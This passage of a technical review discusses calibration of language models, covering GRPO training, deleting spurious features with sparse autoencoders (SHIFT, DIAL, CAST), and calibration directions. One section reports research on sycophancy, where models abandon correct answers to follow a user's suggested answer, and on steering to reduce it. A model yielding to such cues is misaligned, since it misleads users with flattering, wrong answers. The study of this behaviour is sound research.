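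Here, GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons across the three models and four datasets, mostly because accuracy improved. On CommonsenseQA, the models had little room to become more confident because their average confidence, estimated as before from the sum of accuracy and ECE, was already 97–98 per cent before training. It was 98–99 per cent afterwards.

The cause seems to be the written reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question before training, and in 95 to almost 100 per cent of them the final token had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the reasoning with text from another question that led to a different answer, the models switched to that answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore repeats the conclusion of the preceding text, as research on phrases in written reasoning also suggested.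 This means GRPO has few responses with lower confidence to reinforce.

The supervised fine-tuned models answered without reasoning, so their lower ECE could come from the training objective, the lack of reasoning or both. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best checkpoint, which may make all the trained models' results look better than they should.

A calibration-aware version of GRPO adds a separate loss on the final token. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen answer if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. Using equal probabilities for wrong answers keeps the chosen answer's probability from dropping below the others, which would contradict the reasoning.

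In a two-option task, a model that matched these targets exactly would be overconfident by half its error rate. If 70 per cent of its answers are right, for example, the average target for the chosen answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is 15 points above its accuracy. On OpenAI Moderation the gap would be 5 to 6 points, compared with measured ECEs of 7 to 9 points, so the choice of targets may explain most of the remaining error.

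Simple recalibration reduced ECE further than the new loss did on its own. The table compares them on OpenAI Moderation, using isotonic regression fitted on part of the same dataset:

| Model | GRPO, ECE | GRPO recalibrated, ECE | New loss, ECE | New loss recalibrated, ECE | GRPO, AUROC | New loss, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.122 | 0.048 | 0.087 | 0.034 | 0.567 | 0.779 |
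| Qwen3-4B | 0.110 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.785 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.107 | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.766 | 0.772 |

Combining the new loss with recalibration gave the lowest ECE for all three models. When Yaldiz and colleagues applied the same corrections to XSTest, the combination was again best for the two smaller models, with ECEs of 0.072 and 0.039. For the largest model, plain GRPO with recalibration did better, with an ECE of 0.016 compared with 0.035 for the combination.

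The new loss has a clearer advantage in AUROC, which recalibration can barely improve. The gain is large for the smallest model and negligible for the largest. Supervised fine-tuning separated right from wrong answers at least as well on the same dataset, with AUROCs of 0.780, 0.838 and 0.834, but its accuracy was 0.4 to 5 points lower.

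## Removing spurious features from a model's activations

Researchers can also delete a spurious feature inside the model that gives the answers, using edits like those that removed hedging from reward models. These edits change the model's internal record of the cue and leave the input unchanged. Most studies measured only accuracy. The one that measured calibration, on hospital notes, found lower ECE after deletion in most comparisons, but the way the researchers weighted their training data probably caused much of the error that deletion reduced.

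### Directions and dictionary units

We can treat an activation as a point in a high-dimensional space, and a feature as a direction in that space. Fein and colleagues found the direction for hedging by subtracting average activations, then removed each activation's component along it. This method requires examples sorted by the feature, so researchers have to know which feature they are looking for.

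A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody has named in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of dictionary unit $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the unit is active (zero for most units), $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. A person or another language model works out what a unit represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Setting $f_i$ to zero then deletes the unit's contribution.

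Deleting a unit and removing its direction can have different effects. Suppose one unit has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. Their contributions sum to (5, 4). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (3, 4), the second unit's contribution. Removing everything along (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), so it also removes part of the second unit's contribution. This gets rid of traces of the cue that the dictionary assigned to other units, but it can also damage legitimate features that point in a similar direction.

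Removing a feature from a trained model without retraining it can also leave the model underconfident, as in the two-feature case.

### SHIFT on professional biographies

Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, uses a sparse autoencoder and human judgement to choose which features to remove. They tested it on telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in their training data were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no bias-conflicting examples for a method such as Group DRO to emphasise. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

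They trained a simple classifier on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and then applied SHIFT in four steps:

1. Estimate how much the loss on the correct label, $-\log p$, would rise if each unit were zero. A unit whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 has an effect of 0.21. Integrated gradients make this affordable for thousands of units.
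2. Keep the units with large effects, which numbered 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
3. Read the texts that activate each of these units, and delete those that have nothing to do with the profession. Marks and colleagues deleted 55 and 43.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same biased data, using the edited activations.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The columns for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting biographies are calculated from the published accuracies, which measure how often each classifier's answers match profession and how often they match gender.

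| Model | Classifier | All | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Units deleted | 88.5 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Units deleted, retrained | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Pythia-70M | Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Units deleted | 76.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
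| Gemma-2-2B | Units deleted, retrained | 95.0 | 97.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Trained on balanced data | 95.0 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

The original Pythia classifier misclassified three quarters of the female professors and male nurses. After deletion and retraining, both models did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Deleting the same number of random units changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which units were deleted. In Gemma, deletion alone removed most of the dependence on gender but also lowered accuracy on bias-aligned biographies by 22 points. Retraining recovered nearly all of that loss, and little of the gender bias returned.

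Marks and colleagues do not measure calibration, so their study does not show whether SHIFT improves it. Their accuracy figures do show how large the effect could be. If the Pythia classifier's average confidence stayed at 95 per cent, the gap between confidence and accuracy would fall from 33 points to 2, entirely because accuracy improved. As in the two-feature case, temperature scaling could help only if it were fitted on labels from the balanced data, and SHIFT does not need those labels.

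Critics objected in 2025 that the dataset is too simple to show that a sparse autoencoder is useful. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia's early activations. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent in its worst group, compared with 93.1 and 89.0 for SHIFT. On the later layer that SHIFT's classifier used, overall accuracy was only 86.5 per cent. Deleting just the ten units closest to the input gave 85.6 per cent accuracy without retraining, nearly as high as deleting all 55. SHIFT may therefore have worked here mainly by indirectly deleting gendered words. It can still reveal a cue nobody suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete.

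### DIAL and image embeddings

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that deletes features from CLIP without labels or retraining. CLIP is a model that matches images with written descriptions. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair".

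DIAL starts from a description of the spurious feature, such as "male". It scores each dictionary unit by how much more active the unit is on images that CLIP classifies as male, multiplied by the similarity between the unit's direction and CLIP's embedding of the description. The highest-scoring units define a subspace, and DIAL removes some or all of an image's component in that subspace. It does this only for images that look atypical of the class CLIP assigned them to.

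With the larger of the two main CLIP models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 31.9 to 68.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 83.7 to 82.6. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.4 to 85.2 per cent and average accuracy from 81.2 to 86.9. On COVID-19 X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 44.8 to 48.3 per cent. A variant that searches for spurious features automatically raised the smaller CLIP model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by less than a point.

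Yalavarthi and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their study doesn't show whether removing spurious features improves calibration either. Calibration is worth checking here because CLIP computes its confidence by applying a softmax to cosine similarities, which depend on the direction of an embedding but not on its length. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along the core feature and 0.8 along the spurious one. Deleting the spurious component raises the embedding's similarity to a phrase that points along the core feature from 0.6 to 1. The differences between classes also grow, so CLIP can become more confident even though the image contains no more evidence than before. DIAL could therefore raise accuracy and still leave the model overconfident.

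### Directions behind sycophancy and other cues

A cue such as "I think the answer is C" can make a language model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise have got right. CaliDist used this susceptibility to adjust confidence. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the susceptibility in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of cue, including suggested answers, irrelevant facts, misleading worked examples and a fabricated earlier reply from the model. The five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

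For each cue, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and divided them into those where the model followed the cue and those where it kept its correct answer. The direction $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1. When the model answered new questions, they subtracted a fixed multiple of $d$ from its activations at the last token. For each model, they chose the single multiple that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90 per cent of the answers that had stayed correct despite the cue.

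The last column below is a rough break-even point calculated from the other two. If the cue misleads the model on a smaller share of its answers than this, the edit causes more errors than it corrects.

| Model | Errors corrected (%) | Right answers kept (%) | Break-even share misled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4 | 96.4 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2 | 90.4 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6 | 97.7 | 14 |
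| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7 | 92.8 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 94.8 | 21 |

A random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5 per cent of the errors, so the chosen directions do affect the answers. But the edit left at least 80 per cent of the errors uncorrected. On the same questions without a cue, where there was no bias to correct, the edit lowered accuracy to between 94 and 98 per cent, while a random direction left accuracy at 99 per cent. The edit is therefore worthwhile only when misleading cues are common.

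A single edit does not deal with all cues. In a separate test on Llama with a stronger edit, editing along a cue's own direction corrected 29.2 per cent of the errors, while using directions from other cues corrected 21.9 per cent on average. How far the directions overlap depends on the model. The directions also appear to arise mostly in later training. Four of the five pretrained models were swayed by cues at most 4 per cent as often as their finished versions. In OLMo, the share of known answers lost to a cue rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning.

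Gupta and colleagues report no calibration measure, although they read the probability of every answer letter and could have calculated one. Their study therefore does not show whether removing the cue improves calibration. Each direction $d$ separates cases where the model ended up wrong from cases where it ended up right. The prompts in both groups contain the cue, so $d$ does not represent the cue's presence and may include a general signal of correctness. If subtracting $d$ lowered ECE, the improvement might have little to do with the cue.

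### Artefacts in hospital notes, where calibration was measured

Among these tests, only the one in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) includes calibration results. The models predict whether a patient will die within 30 days, using notes written when the patient leaves intensive care. These notes contain section markers, list symbols and placeholders for removed names, which may correlate with the outcome because of local documentation habits but do not describe the patient's condition.

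Their method, CAST, freezes the lower layers of a clinical text model and trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the last frozen layer. A language model labels each dictionary unit three times, and CAST deletes a unit only if it is labelled a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality all three times. Roughly half of the units that received such a label at least once received it all three times. CAST then trains the upper layers on the edited activations, as in the two-feature case where the model is never given the spurious feature.

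The comparisons include ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning on notes from which the researchers had directly removed the artefacts. Each cell gives ECE followed by AUROC, which here is the chance that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived. TopK and Matryoshka are two sparse autoencoder designs.

| Text model and layer | Ordinary | Artefacts removed from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
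|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.225 / 0.832 | 0.295 / 0.855 | 0.215 / 0.858 | 0.174 / 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.212 / 0.825 | 0.223 / 0.823 | 0.216 / 0.843 | 0.133 / 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.391 / 0.867 | 0.297 / 0.857 | 0.288 / 0.874 | 0.346 / 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.329 / 0.856 | 0.313 / 0.837 | 0.238 / 0.852 | 0.222 / 0.853 |

CAST lowered both ECE and the Brier score in the same seven of eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. These results are consistent with the idea that removing spurious features improves calibration, but the errors are very large for a task in which only 3.6 per cent of the test patients died. Predicting a 3.6 per cent risk for everyone would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.035, better than the best CAST model's 0.051.

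Much of this comes from the training loss. Because deaths are rare, Mu and Chen gave each one about 26 times the weight of a survival. As in the earlier waterbirds example, such weighting inflates the predicted probability of the rarer outcome, here turning a true risk of 3.7 per cent into a prediction of about 50 per cent. They also used focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right and tends to keep predictions away from 0 and 1. If the ordinary models overestimated risk throughout, their average predicted risk was between 25 and 43 per cent. For most patients, they would then predict survival with too little confidence, whereas shortcuts are supposed to cause overconfidence.

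Dividing the odds by 26 would correct most of the effect of the weighting, as in the conversion between prevalences for chest X-rays. Mu and Chen's calibration tables include no baseline recalibrated by this correction, temperature scaling or any other method, so CAST's advantage over a properly recalibrated model is unknown.

The F1 scores also suggest that CAST mainly shifted the predicted risks downwards. At a decision threshold of 50 per cent, CAST with the TopK design raised the F1 score of Clinical-Longformer at layer 11 from 0.176 to 0.279. When each model's threshold was tuned on validation data, the score rose only from 0.329 to 0.341. None of the improvements with tuned thresholds was statistically significant in the eight comparisons.

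Removing the artefacts from the text tests more directly whether they caused the miscalibration. Doing so lowered ECE for Clinical-Longformer but raised it for ClinicalBERT. As a useful control, Mu and Chen also compared deleting artefact units with deleting equally many units related to mortality. Deleting the artefact units improved performance and deleting the mortality-related units worsened it, but Mu and Chen measured performance by F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, not by ECE.

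Mu and Chen resampled the test patients 10,000 times and found $p < 0.001$ for all seven reductions in ECE. This shows that the two finished models differ, but each set-up was trained only once, and another run of the same method might have a different ECE. The autoencoder's dictionary may also vary between runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that only 21 per cent of features in a different clinical model reappeared when the autoencoder started from another random seed.

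The evidence that CAST improved the ranking of patients is somewhat better, since recalibrating all patients in the same way could not have improved their ranking. With ClinicalBERT, AUROC rose in all four comparisons, significantly in three. With Clinical-Longformer, it rose in one and fell in three.

Mu and Chen also tested the models on 42,548 older notes from the same hospital. CAST had a lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, which included a third autoencoder design. Mu and Chen do not regard this as a test of distribution shift, and they did not group the notes by whether the artefacts were misleading. The two-feature case gives no reason to expect better calibration where the training correlation still holds, so the lower ECE on these notes is another sign that the improvement had a different cause.

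The models may also still use some questionable cues. In one ClinicalBERT model, the concept that pushed predictions most strongly towards death was a "soft" abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually a reassuring finding. There was no reason to delete it with CAST, because it is a medical observation rather than a formatting artefact.

### Where a model represents its confidence

Some edits change a model's confidence without altering any spurious feature. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) describes earlier research by Stolfo and colleagues on entropy neurons. These neurons sit in a language model's final layers and change how spread out the output probabilities are, with little effect on which answer is most likely.

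They can do this because the model rescales its last activation to a standard size before converting it into scores for the possible tokens. Some directions in the activation have almost no effect on those scores. An entropy neuron adds length in those directions, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. Suppose the part of the activation that affects the scores has length 5, and the neuron adds another 5 at right angles to it. The total length becomes 7.1, so the rescaling makes the scores smaller by a factor of 1.4. For the four options with scores 3, 1, 0 and 0 used earlier, the leading option's probability falls from 0.81 to 0.67. This is temperature scaling inside the network, except that the neuron can apply a different temperature to each question.

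Joshi and colleagues looked for similar adjustments in earlier layers. They converted the activation after each layer into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and measured accuracy and ECE. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on MMLU began to rise around layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell over the last few layers. The model's answers were mostly fixed by then, but its confidence in them was still changing. Two Llama models and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns.

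From the last three layers they calculated a "calibration direction", the average of the changes those layers make to the activation:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i - A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i - A_{i-1}\rVert},$$

where $A_i$ is the activation after layer $i$. Adding a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ lowered ECE and maximum calibration error without reducing accuracy. The direction came from humanities questions but also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA.

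This is a form of recalibration. Adding $\hat{c}$ strengthens a correction that the model's last layers already make, and the formula does not depend on whether a question contains a misleading cue. Joshi and colleagues do not compare the method with temperature scaling in their main results. The calibration direction they found in Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or Llama-2, so each model would need its own. Entropy neurons do not seem to explain the direction's effect, since it was not confined to the parts of the activation that the final conversion ignores, and discarding the weakest 5 to 15 per cent of that conversion's components changed ECE only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

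### Why one unit is unlikely to be enough

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found no single dictionary unit that represented whether an answer was right, and which developers could therefore adjust alone. They gave 11 language models right and wrong answers to the same questions and tried to distinguish them using the models' activations. Individual units from existing sparse autoencoders explained less than 6 per cent of the variance. A linear probe, which combines all the numbers in an activation, reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA.

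The signal is still fairly compact. Detection was best with 2 to 8 dimensions and worsened as more were added. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. In these few dimensions, comparing an activation's distances to the average activations for right and wrong answers worked about as well as the trained probe. Erasing the subspace reduced detection to chance, and steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its rate of false answers by 9.1 points.

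Cho and colleagues use "confidence" for this internal signal of correctness, which is different from the confidence that a user sees. They turn the two distances into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{conf}(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_{\text{right}}\rVert}}{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_{\text{right}}\rVert} + e^{-\lVert x-\mu_{\text{wrong}}\rVert}}.$$

With distances of 2 and 3, this gives 0.73. If every activation were twice as long, the distances would be 4 and 6 and the result would be 0.88. The ranking of answers would stay the same, so a high AUROC doesn't make this number calibrated. Probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. On ordinary questions, the probes did no better than measures based on the model's outputs.

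These results are evidence against correcting confidence through a single unit, but not necessarily against deleting a spurious feature. A model can represent a cue such as gendered words in a few units even if it represents correctness across many. Deleting ten units close to the input produced most of SHIFT's effect before retraining, though the full method deleted dozens.

### Deleting a cue and adjusting confidence

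Steering and interventions on entropy neurons or the calibration direction can all change ECE, but only deleting the spurious feature tests whether it caused the miscalibration. In the two-feature case, once the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, an internal adjustment equivalent to a temperature of 2 lowers ECE from 0.41 to 0.29 but leaves accuracy at 50 per cent. Deleting the feature and retraining lowers ECE to zero and raises accuracy to 80 per cent.

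Changing the cue in the input would show whether a real model has stopped using the spurious feature or has only had its confidence adjusted. If a biography's pronouns change from "she" to "he", a classifier that no longer uses gender should keep the same answer and confidence. If only its confidence was adjusted, it may still switch its answer from nurse to professor, but with less confidence.

SHIFT's experiment would need few additions to test calibration properly. Its balanced biographies already include female professors and male nurses, so researchers could use them to measure the ECE of the original classifier, a recalibrated version, a version with the gender units deleted, and a version with the same number of random units deleted. If deleting the gender units corrected the classifier's confidence and recalibration did not, that would be evidence that removing spurious features improves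 calibration, which none of these studies has yet provided.
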